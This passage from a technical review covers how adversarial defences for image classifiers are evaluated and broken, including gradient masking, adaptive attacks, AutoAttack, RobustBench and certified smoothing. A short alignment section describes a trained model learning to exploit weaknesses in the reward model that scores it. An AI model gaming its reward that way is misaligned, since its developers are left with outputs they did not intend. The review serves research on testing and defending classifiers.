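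These symptoms are all failures of the attack, so they show that a robustness figure is unreliable, not that the classifier is weak. Every defence with obfuscated gradients that Athalye and colleagues knew of had at least one symptom, but they did not claim that checking for the symptoms would catch every case. The guided denoiser is fully differentiable and has no randomness, and its accuracy was overestimated only because the original attack left the denoiser out.

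### Adversarial logit pairing and the number of steps

A defence can also mislead an evaluator when its gradients are usable but the attack stops too soon. Kannan, Kurakin and Goodfellow (2018), in *Adversarial Logit Pairing*, added a penalty to adversarial training that pushes a clean image x and its attacked version x′ towards the same logits:

training loss + λ · average of ‖Z(x) − Z(x′)‖²

where λ sets the weight of the penalty. Ordinary adversarial training teaches a network that both images show a cat. Kannan and colleagues hoped that the penalty would also teach it that they are versions of the same picture. On ImageNet, with targeted attacks at 16/255, they reported 27.9% accuracy, compared with 3.9% for PGD training on a mixture of clean and attacked images. Their attacks took at most ten steps.

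Engstrom, Ilyas and Athalye (2018), in *Evaluating and Understanding the Robustness of Adversarial Logit Pairing*, tested a network that Kannan and colleagues had released. Raising the number of PGD steps in the released code from 20 to 100 lowered the network's accuracy considerably. A targeted attack with up to 1,000 steps reduced accuracy to 0.6% and made the network predict the target class 98.6% of the time. An untargeted attack reduced accuracy to 0.1%.

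Ten steps of 2/255 can move a pixel by more than 16/255, so distance was not the obstacle. Engstrom and colleagues plotted the loss around several images and found it lower and bumpier than on an ordinary network. The attack therefore needed more steps to succeed, but slowing an attack down does not make a classifier more robust.

Kannan and colleagues accepted Engstrom and colleagues' result for the released network but said that their own published figures came from other models, which they had not released. *Logit Pairing Methods Can Fool Gradient-Based Attacks* (Mosbach, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2018) also points out that this network had been trained on clean images, whereas Kannan and colleagues mainly recommended combining the penalty with adversarial training.

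Mosbach and colleagues therefore trained several versions themselves. They also tested logit squeezing, a cheaper method from the same paper that simply penalises large logits. The table shows accuracy on MNIST at a budget of 0.3:

| Training method | 40 small PGD steps | 200 larger steps | 200 larger steps, 10,000 restarts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logit squeezing | 70.6% | 39.0% | 5.0% |
| PGD training | 95.2% | 92.7% | 88.0% |
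| PGD training on half the images | 95.6% | 93.1% | 88.2% |
| The same, with adversarial logit pairing | 97.2% | 95.3% | 89.9% |

Logit squeezing provided almost no protection. Adversarial logit pairing may add a little to adversarial training, but the gain was under two points here, and it became a drop of about two points when every training image was attacked. Mosbach and colleagues acknowledge that even the small gain might come from a loss surface that is harder to search.

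### Attacks without gradients

An evaluator who suspects that the gradients are unreliable can use an attack that does not need them. Uesato and colleagues adapted Simultaneous Perturbation Stochastic Approximation (SPSA), an optimisation method from 1992. It picks a random direction v, in which every entry is +1 or −1, and measures the attack's loss J a short distance η away on both sides of the image. The estimated gradient is

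[J(x + ηv) − J(x − ηv)] / (2η) · v

The attack averages this over many random directions, takes a step, and moves the image back within the budget, as PGD does.

SPSA can estimate a gradient through a rounding step because η is not infinitely small. In the earlier two-pixel example, with η = 0.1 and v = (−1, 1), the two test images round to (0.2, 0.6) and (0.4, 0.4). Their margins are −0.25 and 0.15, so the estimate is (2, −2). For v = (1, 1), both margins are −0.05 and the estimate is zero. The average of the two estimates is (1, −1), the same gradient that BPDA used, and the attacker did not need to know that the defence uses rounding.

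Uesato and colleagues used SPSA to reduce the ImageNet accuracy of a classifier protected by JPEG compression from 15% to 0% at 2/255. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, their version of PixelDefend had 75% accuracy against transferred FGSM examples and 10% under SPSA. Athalye and colleagues obtained a similar figure, 9%, with BPDA, a quite different method.

PGD adversarial training also passed this check. Accuracy was 47% under PGD and 51% under SPSA, and only 0.2% of the images were misclassified under SPSA but not under PGD. *Are Labels Required for Improving Adversarial Robustness?* (2019) reports a similar result for a later adversarially trained network, with 61.1% accuracy under PGD and 64.9% under SPSA. However, SPSA is much slower. The 2019 test used 40 steps with a batch of 8,192 for each, or more than 300,000 evaluations of the network per image.

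SPSA can also fail on a network whose gradients are misleading. On the MNIST network trained with logit squeezing, Mosbach and colleagues found that a single run of SPSA left accuracy at 54.1%, while PGD with 10,000 restarts reduced it to 5.0%. A loss surface with many local maxima can trap any attack that searches in small steps, whether it computes the gradient exactly or estimates it.

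## The argument that attacks must come before defences

Athalye and colleagues broke most of the defences accepted at ICLR 2018 and concluded that many researchers were working in the wrong order. In their conference slides, they advised researchers to "learn to break defenses before you try to build them". "Attack-first" describes this position but is not an established name for it.

The slides present the advice as a corollary of a remark about ciphers by the cryptographer Bruce Schneier. In his newsletter, *Crypto-Gram*, Schneier (1998) wrote that anyone can create a cipher that they themselves cannot break, and that the hard part is creating one that nobody else can break after years of analysis. Some people call this "Schneier's Law", although Schneier (2015) noted in *Amateurs Produce Amateur Cryptography* that the idea is much older. The 1998 memo also gives the practical advice that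 newcomers should practise on ciphers that others have already broken, then break something new, and only then design their own.

In *Why the Worst Cryptography is in the Systems that Pass Initial Analysis*, Schneier describes a client with no training in cryptography who wanted his own cipher. Schneier's company broke the first version in a day, the second in two days, and then the third. The fourth survived the 40 hours the contract paid for, and the client was happy. Schneier thought the client was in a way worse off than at the start, when his cipher had been obviously flawed.

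### The argument in four steps

Applied to classifiers, the argument runs as follows:

1. A claim of robustness covers every perturbation that the threat model allows.
2. Nobody can try them all, so the evidence for the claim is usually that an attack searched and found nothing.
3. A failed search supports the claim only if the attack would probably have found an adversarial example had there been one.
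4. So nobody has good reason to believe that a defence works until there is a strong attack to test it with.

Adversarial training adds a second reason. The attack is part of the training method, so the defence cannot exist without it.

The step about every perturbation follows from the definition of robust accuracy, and it is what makes robustness harder to measure than ordinary accuracy. Ordinary accuracy is an average, so a random sample of test images gives an unbiased estimate. Uesato and colleagues point out that loss under attack is biased, because an attack can only miss the worst perturbation or find it. Testing more images does not remove this bias. They define a model's obscurity to an attack as

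obscurity = true worst-case loss − loss under the attack

where both losses are averages over the data. Nobody can compute the first term for a large network, but a researcher can still ask whether the evaluation would detect adversarial inputs if the model had any. The third step of the argument is a version of that question. An evaluation that only transfers examples from another model gives a poor answer, because even a perfect attack on the other model may not fool this one.

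The claim that nobody can try every perturbation has exceptions. An evaluator can search small rotations and shifts of an image by brute force, and for some classifiers a proof can replace the search.

A calculation shows how much depends on the third step. Suppose that one in five new defences is robust. If an attack breaks 90% of the others, a defence that survives it has a 71% chance of being robust. If the attack breaks only 10% of the others, surviving it raises that chance from 20% to just 22%.

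### Planting a weakness to test the attack

In *Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations*, Zimmermann, Brendel and colleagues (2022) introduced a way to check whether an attack would have found a weakness. They plant an adversarial example in a copy of the defended network and run the original attack on the copy.

To test an attack, researchers sample random points around each test image, some well inside the perturbation budget and others exactly on its edge. They replace only the network's last layer, using a new layer that has two classes. They train this layer to put the original image and the inner points in one class and the edge points in the other. If it separates the two groups perfectly, every edge point is an adversarial example within the budget. The attack passes if it finds an adversarial example for at least 95% of the images. A random search with about as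 many tries shows whether the test was too easy.

Zimmermann and colleagues applied the test to thirteen published defences that stronger attacks could break. For eleven of them, the original attack failed the test. One of these defences, by Anindya Sarkar and colleagues, had a reported robust accuracy of 60.15%, but its attack found the planted examples only 4% of the time. The code had let some of the network's internal statistics change during the attack. Once Zimmermann and colleagues froze these statistics and raised the number of PGD steps from 20 to 75, the attack found every planted example and cut the defence's accuracy to 1% or less.

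The test misses some errors. One flawed evaluation passed because its attack was sound, even though its users had given the attack the network's predicted labels instead of the correct ones. On images the network already misclassified, the attack sometimes corrected the mistake. In another case, the planted examples were so easy to find that random search succeeded more than 75% of the time.

Zimmermann and colleagues compare a defence to a theorem and its evaluation to a proof. A mathematician can reject a proof for one faulty line, without showing that the theorem is false. They argue that reviewers should likewise be able to reject a robustness claim because the attack used to test it was too weak, without having to break the defence. This puts the burden of proof on the defender, which seems right given how many defences have failed.

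### Why earlier attacks are not enough

Carlini (2018), in *Recommendations for Evaluating Adversarial Example Defenses*, used a toy cipher to explain why a defence has to face new attacks as well as old ones. Rot-13 replaces each letter with the one 13 places later in the alphabet, and anyone can decode it by moving back 13 places. A designer could "fix" the cipher by moving 14 places instead. The old attack would fail, but the new cipher would be no more secure, because an attacker could simply move back 14 places.

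Similarly, there are often thousands of ways to make a fixed attack on a classifier fail without removing any adversarial examples. Carlini estimated that the defences in well over half of the 200 or more papers then online already withstood attackers who used only existing methods, so another such defence would add nothing. He also objected that researchers often compare 90% accuracy for their own defence under old attacks with 10% for an earlier defence under an attack designed to break it.

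Carlini later marked the essay as out of date and referred readers to the longer guidelines that he and others published in 2019. In these, Carlini and colleagues ask researchers who have finished a defence to change sides and try as hard as they can to break it. Some of their main checks are:

| Check | Reason |
|---|---|
| State what the attacker wants, knows and may change | Without this, nobody can test the claim |
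| Attack the complete defence, with a loss chosen for it | Existing attacks and their settings suit earlier defences |
| Double the number of steps | If the attack then succeeds more often, it had stopped too early |
| Use attacks that differ from each other and from the training attack | Near-identical attacks tend to fail together, and a network can overfit to the attack used in training |
| Fix the random choices of a random defence | If the attack still fails, it probably has a fault |
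| Remove the protective parts and attack the rest | If the rest still looks robust, something else is stopping the attack |
| Try a new attack on a defence that is known to be weak | The new attack may be unable to break anything |
| Count an image as robust only if it survives every attack | Different attacks may fool different images |

The last check can change a result greatly. Suppose one attack fools the classifier on the first two of five images and another fools it on the third and fourth. Accuracy is 60% under each attack alone, but the classifier labels only the fifth image correctly under both, so the defence's accuracy is at most 20%.

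Carlini and colleagues warn against following the list mechanically. They expect that some useless defences would pass every check, and they note that PGD adversarial training, one of the strongest defences of the time, does not pass them all. They also see no reason to study attackers who do not know about the defence. Carlini and Wagner included such attackers in their 2017 tests of ten detectors solely to show that some detectors failed even against them, and they regretted not making that purpose clear.

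The guidelines also recommend that researchers publish their code and trained models. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner spent five times as long rebuilding the ICLR 2018 defences as attacking them. Only about one paper independently re-evaluated old defences for every ten that proposed new ones.

### Thirteen defences in 2020

Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020), in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, examined whether defences had improved along with the advice. Hardly any designers used adaptive attacks in 2017, about a third did in 2018, and nearly all did by 2020. The team substantially reduced the accuracy of all thirteen defences it chose from three leading conferences, using only well-known techniques.

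One of the thirteen, k-Winners-Take-All, is designed to mask its gradients. Each layer keeps only its largest outputs, a tenth of them in the version tested, and sets the rest to zero. If two outputs are 0.50 and 0.49 and only one can stay, the layer passes on (0.50, 0). A tiny change to the image can reverse their order, so that the layer passes on (0, 0.50) instead. The loss therefore resembles a staircase with many small, irregular steps. The gradient describes only the step on which the image lies and gives no information about the jump to the next.

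The designers had attacked the network with 20 to 40 gradient steps and with examples transferred from another network. When Tramèr and colleagues ran PGD for 400 steps, the loss jumped up and down and the attack seemed to succeed only by chance. They concluded that they needed the overall slope across the jumps rather than the local slope between them. At each of 100 attack steps, they estimated the average slope around the image from 20,000 random perturbations. They describe this as a black-box attack, which would compare losses at different points. Their printed formula instead averages the network's own gradients, which would miss the jumps, so the formula is probably a mistake.

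On CIFAR-10, with perturbations of up to 8/255, the attack reduced the accuracy of an ordinarily trained network from a claimed 13.1% to 0%. It reduced the accuracy of an adversarially trained version from 50.0% to 0.16%. The same architecture reaches more than 40% with adversarial training alone, so adding the defence had made adversarial training less effective.

The second example needed no new idea. Tianyu Pang and colleagues had trained a group of networks to disagree about the wrong classes, so that one perturbation would be less likely to fool them all. They tested this defence with many attacks, but three were closely related, and each of those three took only ten steps of a tenth of the perturbation budget, too few to cross the allowed range from one edge to the other.

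The results contained two warning signs. The group appeared more robust than a leading adversarially trained network (30.4% against 27.8% at a budget of 0.02), and the Basic Iterative Method tended to beat PGD, although the two differ only in where they start. Tramèr and colleagues then strengthened the attack one change at a time, at a budget of 0.01 on CIFAR-10:

| Attack | Accuracy left |
|---|---|
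| Original evaluation | 48.4% |
| PGD with steps three times as large | 26% |
| The same with 50 steps | 20% |
| The same with 250 steps | 10% |
| Three runs per image | 7% |
| Adding the Brendel-Bethge attack | 5% |
| Repeating that attack on the remaining images | 0% |

The Brendel-Bethge attack starts from a misclassified image far from the original and moves towards the original along the boundary between right and wrong answers. Because it approaches from the misclassified side, it can succeed on images where PGD gets stuck.

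Not every defence's accuracy fell to zero. Xuwang Yin and colleagues had paired a classifier with one detector per class, and Tramèr and colleagues at first expected the defence to hold because its designers "seemed to have done everything right". The weakness was in the loss function of the designers' own attack. To pass a cat off as a dog, an attacker has to fool only the dog detector, but the designers' attack raised the score of whichever wrong-class detector scored highest, which might be the fox detector. Tramèr and colleagues targeted each wrong class in turn, which cut accuracy from 30% to 11%. Doubling the steps to 200 and adding ten restarts lowered it by only one more percentage point. That small drop and the defence's simple design persuaded them that they were close to its true accuracy under attack.

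Tramèr and colleagues summed up their experience in an informal "no-free-lunch" theorem: for any attack, someone can build a weak defence that stops it. No fixed attack can therefore satisfy the third step of the argument for every defence. They concluded that people must design each adaptive attack by hand. Automated test suites and attacks written by AI agents have since cast doubt on that conclusion.

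### What has to come first

The argument restricts when people may believe in a defence, but they may invent one at any time. A network can be robust before anyone has an attack strong enough to show it. The decisive attack often has to be designed after the defence, because it must be adapted to that defence. Researchers can prepare beforehand by learning general methods such as PGD and gaining experience in adapting them, as the 2018 slides recommend.

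Mądry and colleagues put the threat model before the attack, in contrast to defending only against known attacks. The 2019 guidelines also begin with the threat model. Starting there is compatible with attack-first research and improves the argument for it, since nobody can judge how strong an attack is without knowing what the attacker is allowed to do. Mądry and colleagues still needed PGD before they could train a robust classifier.

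That dependence is the second reason for developing attacks early, and two of the thirteen defences illustrate it. One is k-Winners-Take-All, and the other is ME-Net, which randomly deletes pixels and reconstructs the image. ME-Net's designers combined it with adversarial training, but their training attack did not average over the random deletions. When Tramèr and colleagues used an attack that did, the combined defence's accuracy fell from 50% to 32%, again below the 40% or more from adversarial training alone.

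The second reason has limits, because training with a one-step attack can also work at standard budgets. But researchers still need a strong attack to detect catastrophic overfitting.

### Certified defences

A certified defence is a real exception to the argument, because a proof replaces the failed search. The best-known method for large networks is randomised smoothing, from *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (2019) by Jeremy Cohen, Elan Rosenfeld and Zico Kolter. It turns any classifier f into a smoothed classifier g, which adds random noise to the image many times and takes a vote:

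g(x) = the class c with the highest probability P[f(x + η) = c]

where η is Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ at every pixel. Let p_A be a lower bound on the probability of the winning class and p_B an upper bound on that of the runner-up. Then g gives the same answer for every perturbation with an L2 length below

R = (σ/2) · [Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B)]

The function Φ gives the probability that a standard normal variable is below a given value, and Φ⁻¹ is its inverse. With σ = 0.5, p_A = 0.9 and p_B = 0.1, Φ⁻¹(p_A) is 1.28 and Φ⁻¹(p_B) is −1.28, so R is 0.64.

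The proof works because a small shift of the image shifts the whole cloud of noisy copies only slightly, and most of the old cloud overlaps with the new one. Whatever f does, a perturbation δ cannot lower the winner's probability below

Φ(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − ‖δ‖₂/σ)

or raise the runner-up's above

Φ(Φ⁻¹(p_B) + ‖δ‖₂/σ)

In the example, a perturbation of length 0.5 could at worst bring the two probabilities to 0.61 and 0.39. They can both reach 0.5 only if the length is at least 0.64.

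Nobody can compute these probabilities exactly for a neural network, so the defender estimates them from random samples, and the certificate has a small, known chance of being wrong. *Accelerated Smoothing* (2024) sets p_B to 1 − p_A to get a simpler radius, σΦ⁻¹(p_A), which needs only the probability of the most likely class. The number of samples limits the radius the defender can certify. If the classifier gives all of 1,000 noisy copies the same class, the defender can be 99.9% confident that p_A is at least 0.993, which gives a radius of 1.23 for σ = 0.5. If it gives all of 100,000 copies the same class, the radius is 1.91.

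The radius guarantees only that the prediction stays the same, and the prediction may be wrong. *Provably Cost-Sensitive Adversarial Defense via Randomized Smoothing* (2023) therefore defines the radius for images that the smoothed classifier classifies correctly. Certified accuracy is the share of test images that are both correctly classified and certified at a given radius.

*AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023), by the research nonprofit FAR.AI, reports figures for DensePure, the leading certified method of 2022. On ImageNet, DensePure had 84% clean accuracy and certified accuracy of 77.8% at an L2 distance of 0.5 and 54.6% at 1.5. FAR.AI gives the distances as 0.5/255 and 1.5/255, but they are almost certainly 0.5 and 1.5, with pixel values on the usual scale from 0 to 1.

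These radii are small for large photographs. An ImageNet image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 colour values, so changing each by 1/255 gives an L2 distance of about 1.5, and changing each by 4/255, the standard L∞ budget, gives about 6.1. A certificate at 1.5 therefore does not cover most of the perturbations allowed in the standard L∞ test.

Carlini and colleagues preferred proofs to attacks wherever proofs were possible, but in 2019 the best uncertified defences often appeared far more robust than certified ones. Zimmermann and colleagues still saw a gap between the two in 2022. Certificates could still be very loose in 2026, as they were for the Mamba text classifier. A certificate also covers only the images it was computed for. Attacks remain useful for certified defences because they show how much of the gap comes from the proof and how much from the network.

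### Whether breaking defences teaches anything lasting

A critic could accept this argument and still doubt that it leads to progress. If researchers break each new defence and someone then proposes another, the field may learn only that particular ideas fail. Carlini's slides for *Lessons Learned from Evaluating the Robustness of Defenses to Adversarial Examples* give this worry some support. They list adversarial training as the first class of effective defences and leave the second blank.

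Carlini also compared the standards of machine learning with those of cryptography. Cryptographers aim for ciphers that an attacker breaks with a probability of 2⁻¹²⁸, and consider a cipher broken at 2⁻¹²⁷. In machine learning, a defence that fails half the time counts as good, and people call it broken only when it fails every time. He concluded that the field was like cryptography before Claude Shannon gave it a mathematical theory in the 1940s.

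The best reply is that methods of attack accumulate even when defences do not. Researchers learned to average over randomness and replace non-differentiable steps in order to break particular defences, and these techniques also worked on later ones. The failure of other defences also made adversarial training more credible. In 2022 Zimmermann and colleagues still described it and its variants as the only uncertified defences that had held up over time.

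But known methods broke the thirteen defences of 2020, so their designers had evidently not learned the earlier lessons. Tramèr and colleagues suspected that this was partly because attack papers usually presented only the final, successful attack and left out how its inventors had found it. They therefore described their own failed attempts as well. The evidence suggests that attack research helps researchers learn how to test defences, but there is much less evidence that it will lead to a robust classifier.

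### Real attackers and published attacks

Justin Gilmer and colleagues objected in 2018 that few real threats are limited to small-norm perturbations. An attacker can rotate an image, stick a patch on an object, or search ordinary photographs for one the classifier gets wrong. FAR.AI adds that making a network robust to one kind of change can make it less robust to another.

This is a serious objection to the usual benchmarks, but it does not weaken the argument, which applies to any threat model. A wider threat model makes the third step harder to satisfy, because the attack has a larger space to search. Carlini and colleagues recommend that anyone who claims general robustness also test rotations, shifts, common kinds of image damage and increasing random noise, without training on them.

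Published attacks may also help people who want to misuse them. Tramèr and colleagues replied that they had followed responsible disclosure, the practice in computer security of telling those affected before telling the public. They contacted the designers of all thirteen defences, and the designers of twelve confirmed the results. They knew of no product that relied on any of the defences. They accepted that someone might use their methods against a real system, but judged that the help to defenders outweighed this risk. Their reply is convincing for research prototypes, but would be weaker for a widely used defence that nobody could quickly replace.

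### Whether the work matters for alignment

Some AI safety researchers doubt that attacks on image classifiers have much to do with alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend. They think researchers oversold this work as a contribution to safety. In their view, adversarial training removes the errors that the attack used in training can find, and may leave only the errors that nobody can see. They also point out that training against one kind of attack often gives little protection against others.

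FAR.AI replies that many alignment methods depend on a helper model. In one common method, a reward model learns to predict which outputs people will approve of, and developers train the main model to get high scores from it. This training searches for outputs that the reward model rates highly, including bad ones that it rates highly by mistake, much as an attack searches for inputs that a classifier gets wrong. If the reward model has weaknesses, the main model may learn to exploit them.

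Greater ability does not seem to remove such weaknesses. FAR.AI researchers trained an opponent to look for mistakes by KataGo, a Go program. Training the opponent took less than 14% of the computing power used to train KataGo, and it won 97% of its games against a version that plays better than any human.

This is a good argument that worst-case failures matter for alignment, but a weaker one for studying changes of 8/255 to small photographs. *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* gives only a 20% chance that anyone will solve adversarial robustness before AI transforms society, and a 35% chance that nobody ever will. FAR.AI was therefore more interested in alignment methods that still work when the helper model has weaknesses than in trying to remove them.

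## Standard attack suites and robustness leaderboards since 2020

Adaptive attacks take skill and time, and by 2020 researchers were publishing defences faster than anyone could break them by hand. In *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, Croce and Hein (2020) therefore combined four attacks into AutoAttack, a fixed test that needs no tuning. They proposed it as the minimum test for any new defence, not as the strongest possible attack.

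### PGD without a step size to choose

The first component, Auto-PGD (APGD), adjusts PGD's step size as it runs. Ordinary PGD uses a fixed step size, and Croce and Hein found that its loss usually stopped rising after a few steps, so longer runs gained little.

APGD starts with a step of 2ε, large enough to move a pixel from one edge of the budget to the other. At set checkpoints it decides whether to halve the step. In a run of 100 steps, the checkpoints come after steps 22, 41, 57, 70, 80, 87, 93 and 99, which leaves a long early stretch for exploring. APGD halves the step in either of two cases:

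- Fewer than 75% of the steps since the last checkpoint raised the loss.
- The step size stayed the same at the last checkpoint, and the highest loss found so far has not improved since then.

After halving the step, APGD goes back to the best point it has found. Each move also combines 75% of the new step with 25% of the previous move, which gives the attack some momentum. APGD therefore settles closer to the top of a peak instead of continuing to jump back and forth over it, as PGD did with steps of 0.03 in the earlier two-pixel example.

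Croce and Hein compared APGD with six versions of PGD on 43 networks. APGD reduced accuracy more than the best of the six on 32 networks with cross-entropy as the loss, and on 37 with the Carlini-Wagner logit margin. The exceptions were mainly networks with masked gradients, on which very large steps worked best.

### A loss that ignores the scale of the logits

Defensive distillation had shown in 2016 that large logits can make the cross-entropy gradient round to zero, and the problem was still causing false results in 2019. A CIFAR-10 network by Matan Atzmon and colleagues classified 81.3% of clean images correctly and 79.7% under APGD with cross-entropy, because most of its gradient entries were exactly zero. Dividing its logits by a constant, which changes no prediction, was enough to make PGD effective. The full AutoAttack reduced its accuracy to 40.2%.

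The logit margin does not vanish in this way, but it still grows and shrinks with the logits, so an extreme rescaling could also disrupt it. Croce and Hein's alternative is the difference of logits ratio (DLR):

DLR = −(z_y − highest other logit) / (highest logit − third-highest logit)

where z_y is the logit of the correct class. For the cat photograph with logits of 4.0, 2.5 and 1.0, this is −(4.0 − 2.5)/(4.0 − 1.0) = −0.5. Multiplying the logits by 100 gives −150/300, which is also −0.5. Once a perturbation has changed the logits to 3.0, 3.2 and 1.0, the ratio is 0.2/2.2, or about 0.09, and a positive value means that the classifier is wrong. The denominator uses the third-highest logit because dividing by the gap between the top two would give −1 for every correctly classified image, leaving the attack nothing to follow.

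The choice of loss mattered more than the automatic step size. The best single version of PGD left an average accuracy of 54.8% across the 43 networks with cross-entropy and 50.5% with DLR. APGD lowered these averages to 54.0% and 48.5%. The logit-margin loss did about as well as DLR on average, but it left accuracy up to 21 points higher on some networks and never more than five points lower.

AutoAttack runs APGD once with cross-entropy loss, then with a targeted version of the DLR loss against each of the nine wrong classes with the highest logits. Targeting one class at a time can lower accuracy much further. One CIFAR-10 network had 48.4% accuracy under five untargeted runs and 35.9% under the targeted runs.

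### FAB and Square Attack

Of the other two components, the Fast Adaptive Boundary attack (FAB) looks for the smallest perturbation that changes the class, as the Carlini-Wagner attack does. Like DeepFool, it treats the boundary between two classes as flat near the current image and moves the image to that boundary. It also repeatedly pulls the result back towards the original image to shorten the perturbation. AutoAttack uses a targeted version because the untargeted one needs a gradient for every class at every step, which takes too much computation on ImageNet's 1,000 classes.

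Square Attack uses no gradients. It changes the colours in a randomly placed square, queries the classifier, and keeps the change only if it brings the classifier closer to an error. AutoAttack allows it 5,000 queries per image.

The four attacks run in sequence, each on the images that the earlier ones failed to get misclassified, and an image counts as robust only if all four fail. No single attack would have been enough. On at least one network, APGD with cross-entropy left accuracy 89 percentage points higher than the most successful attack did. The largest such gap was 70 points for Square Attack, 59 for FAB and less than 12 for targeted APGD.

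### What AutoAttack did to published results

Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on 49 deterministic networks from recent papers. For 48 of them, it gave a lower robust accuracy than the original paper had reported. The drop was more than 10 points for 13 networks and more than 30 points for eight. For the remaining network, AutoAttack's result was within 0.03 points of a PGD evaluation that had used 180 restarts.

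Some of the results on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 were:

| Training method | Reported | APGD, cross-entropy | APGD, targeted DLR | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training with extra unlabelled images | 62.5% | 61.7% | 59.5% | 59.5% |
| Feature scattering | 60.6% | 64.4% | 37.3% | 36.6% |
| Adversarial interpolation | 68.7% | 71.4% | 37.5% | 36.5% |
| Bilateral adversarial training | 58.6% | 59.1% | 33.6% | 29.4% |
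| Restricting the hidden space | 32.3% | 8.2% | 1.1% | 0.3% |

A better-tuned PGD attack with cross-entropy loss would have confirmed the published figures for feature scattering, adversarial interpolation and bilateral training. Only changing the attack's loss and target revealed the error. PGD adversarial training held up well by comparison. The network that Mądry and colleagues released kept 44.0% accuracy under attack, close to the 45.8% in their 2017 paper.

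AutoAttack also worked on randomised defences, with some changes. Against a 2019 defence by Yang and colleagues, Croce and Hein averaged each gradient over 20 passes, and the adversarially trained version's robust accuracy fell from a reported 52.8% to 26.3%. Randomness had little effect on the classifiers of Will Grathwohl and colleagues, so Croce and Hein attacked them without averaging, and one classifier's robust accuracy fell from a reported 47.6% to 9.9%.

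For a few networks, formal proofs limit how far AutoAttack's estimate of robust accuracy can be from the true value. The most robust MNIST network in the study kept 94.0% accuracy under AutoAttack, and a verifier had proved that at least 93.3% of the test images were safe from any allowed perturbation, so its true robust accuracy lies between those two figures. But its designers had trained it to be easy to verify. Most networks have no such proof, so AutoAttack's error on them is unknown.

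### RobustBench and its entry rules

Croce and colleagues made AutoAttack the standard test for RobustBench, their public leaderboard. They accept only classifiers that meet three conditions:

- The gradient with respect to the input is generally not zero, which excludes defences that round the pixels.
- The classifier gives the same output every time it sees the same image.
- Classification does not involve an optimisation loop, as it does in Defense-GAN.

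Defences that break these rules usually make gradient attacks harder without removing adversarial examples, and no standard test works on all of them. The rules therefore exclude many defences whose robustness AutoAttack would be most likely to overestimate. They could also exclude a good defence, and Croce and colleagues promised to relax them if reliable tests became available.

Designers must also publish a paper and share the trained network with the organisers, who run AutoAttack themselves. An entry without a shared network can appear temporarily, marked as unverified. Anyone may submit a stronger attack on an entry, and the leaderboard then shows both the network's accuracy under AutoAttack and its lowest accuracy under any attack.

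AutoAttack warns that its result may be unreliable if Square Attack lowers accuracy by more than 0.2 points after the gradient attacks have finished, which is a sign of gradient masking. A k-Winners-Take-All network, the defence whose loss resembles a staircase, prompted this rule. Its designers had claimed 52.4% accuracy under attack, but AutoAttack reduced this to 18.5%, and restarting Square Attack 30 times reduced it to 7.4%.

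### From 44% to 74% on CIFAR-10

In April 2026 RobustBench listed 98 defended networks for CIFAR-10 at an L∞ budget of 8/255. The table lists the main advances, with the lowest known accuracy for each network. In a name such as WideResNet-94-16, the first number is the depth in layers and the second is the width relative to a standard network.

| Year | Method | Images beyond the CIFAR-10 training set | Network | Robust accuracy |
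|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | PGD training | None | WideResNet-34-10 | 44.0% |
| 2019 | TRADES | None | WideResNet-34-10 | 53.1% |
| 2019 | Adversarial training with unlabelled data | Real images | WideResNet-28-10 | 59.5% |
| 2020 | Larger networks and tuned training | Real images | WideResNet-70-16 | 65.9% |
| 2023 | Training on images from a better diffusion model | 50 million generated images | WideResNet-70-16 | 70.7% |
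| 2024 | Training guided by scaling laws | 300 million generated images | WideResNet-94-16 | 73.7% |

All these results still rely on adversarial training, and most of the gain since 2019 has come from more data and larger networks. The 2020 method reached 57.1% on the same network without extra images, so the extra data added almost nine points. In a set of 2021 entries that used the same 100 million generated images, robust accuracy rose with network size, from 58.5% for a small PreActResNet-18 to 63.4% for a WideResNet-28-10 and 66.1% for a WideResNet-70-16. The quality of the generated images probably matters too, because the 2023 method reached 70.7% on the WideResNet-70-16 with half as many images.

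Progress then slowed. The 73.7% network comes from *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (2024), and it was still first in a ranking in *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (June 2026). CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images, so 300 million generated images are 6,000 times as many. The scaling laws in the 2024 paper predict that robust accuracy will level off at about 90% no matter how much computation is used for training.

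The same paper includes a small test in which people classified perturbed images that had fooled the best network. It estimates that human accuracy would also level off at about 90%, because some of the perturbed images no longer clearly show their original class. If so, perturbations of up to 8/255 can change the content of such small images, and 100% accuracy is the wrong target. People would still be about 16 points more accurate than the best network.

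### ImageNet and the cost in clean accuracy

*VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compared 186 RobustBench entries with ordinary networks and found that the newest entry on any of the four leaderboards dated from 2024. The best ImageNet entry had 78.8% clean accuracy and 62.1% robust accuracy at a perturbation limit of 4/255.

Wang, Li and colleagues (2024) reported a higher ImageNet result, not on that list, in *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale*. Their network, which had a billion parameters and was trained on more than a billion captioned images from the web, reached 71.0% under AutoAttack at the same budget. To reduce computation, they trained mostly on small images with one-step PGD and finished with a short period of three-step PGD at full size. In trials on a smaller network, one-step and three-step PGD in the long first stage led to the same final accuracy, 52.5% under a 20-step attack.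 Using one step instead of three in the short final stage lowered accuracy by about two points.

Robust networks still make more mistakes on clean images. Bunzel found that their clean accuracy was on average 7.6 percentage points lower than that of ordinary networks on CIFAR-10 and 8.5 points lower on ImageNet. Half of the comparisons used an ordinary network of a similar design because no result existed for the same design. The gap is much smaller at the top of the CIFAR-10 leaderboard, where the network with 73.7% accuracy under attack has 93.7% clean accuracy, compared with 94.8% for an ordinarily trained WideResNet-28-10. CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, is much harder. The best network on it classifies 75.2% of clean images correctly and 42.7% under attack.

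### Testing the attacks

A standard test depends on the quality of its attacks, which AttackBench ranks. *Evaluating the Evaluators* (Cinà, Pintor and colleagues, 2025), which describes the benchmark, tested 102 attacks on nine CIFAR-10 and ImageNet networks, counting each implementation of a method separately. Every attack gets the same number of forward and backward passes. This removes an advantage that attacks such as Carlini-Wagner had in earlier comparisons, which often did not count the passes used in their internal search for good settings.

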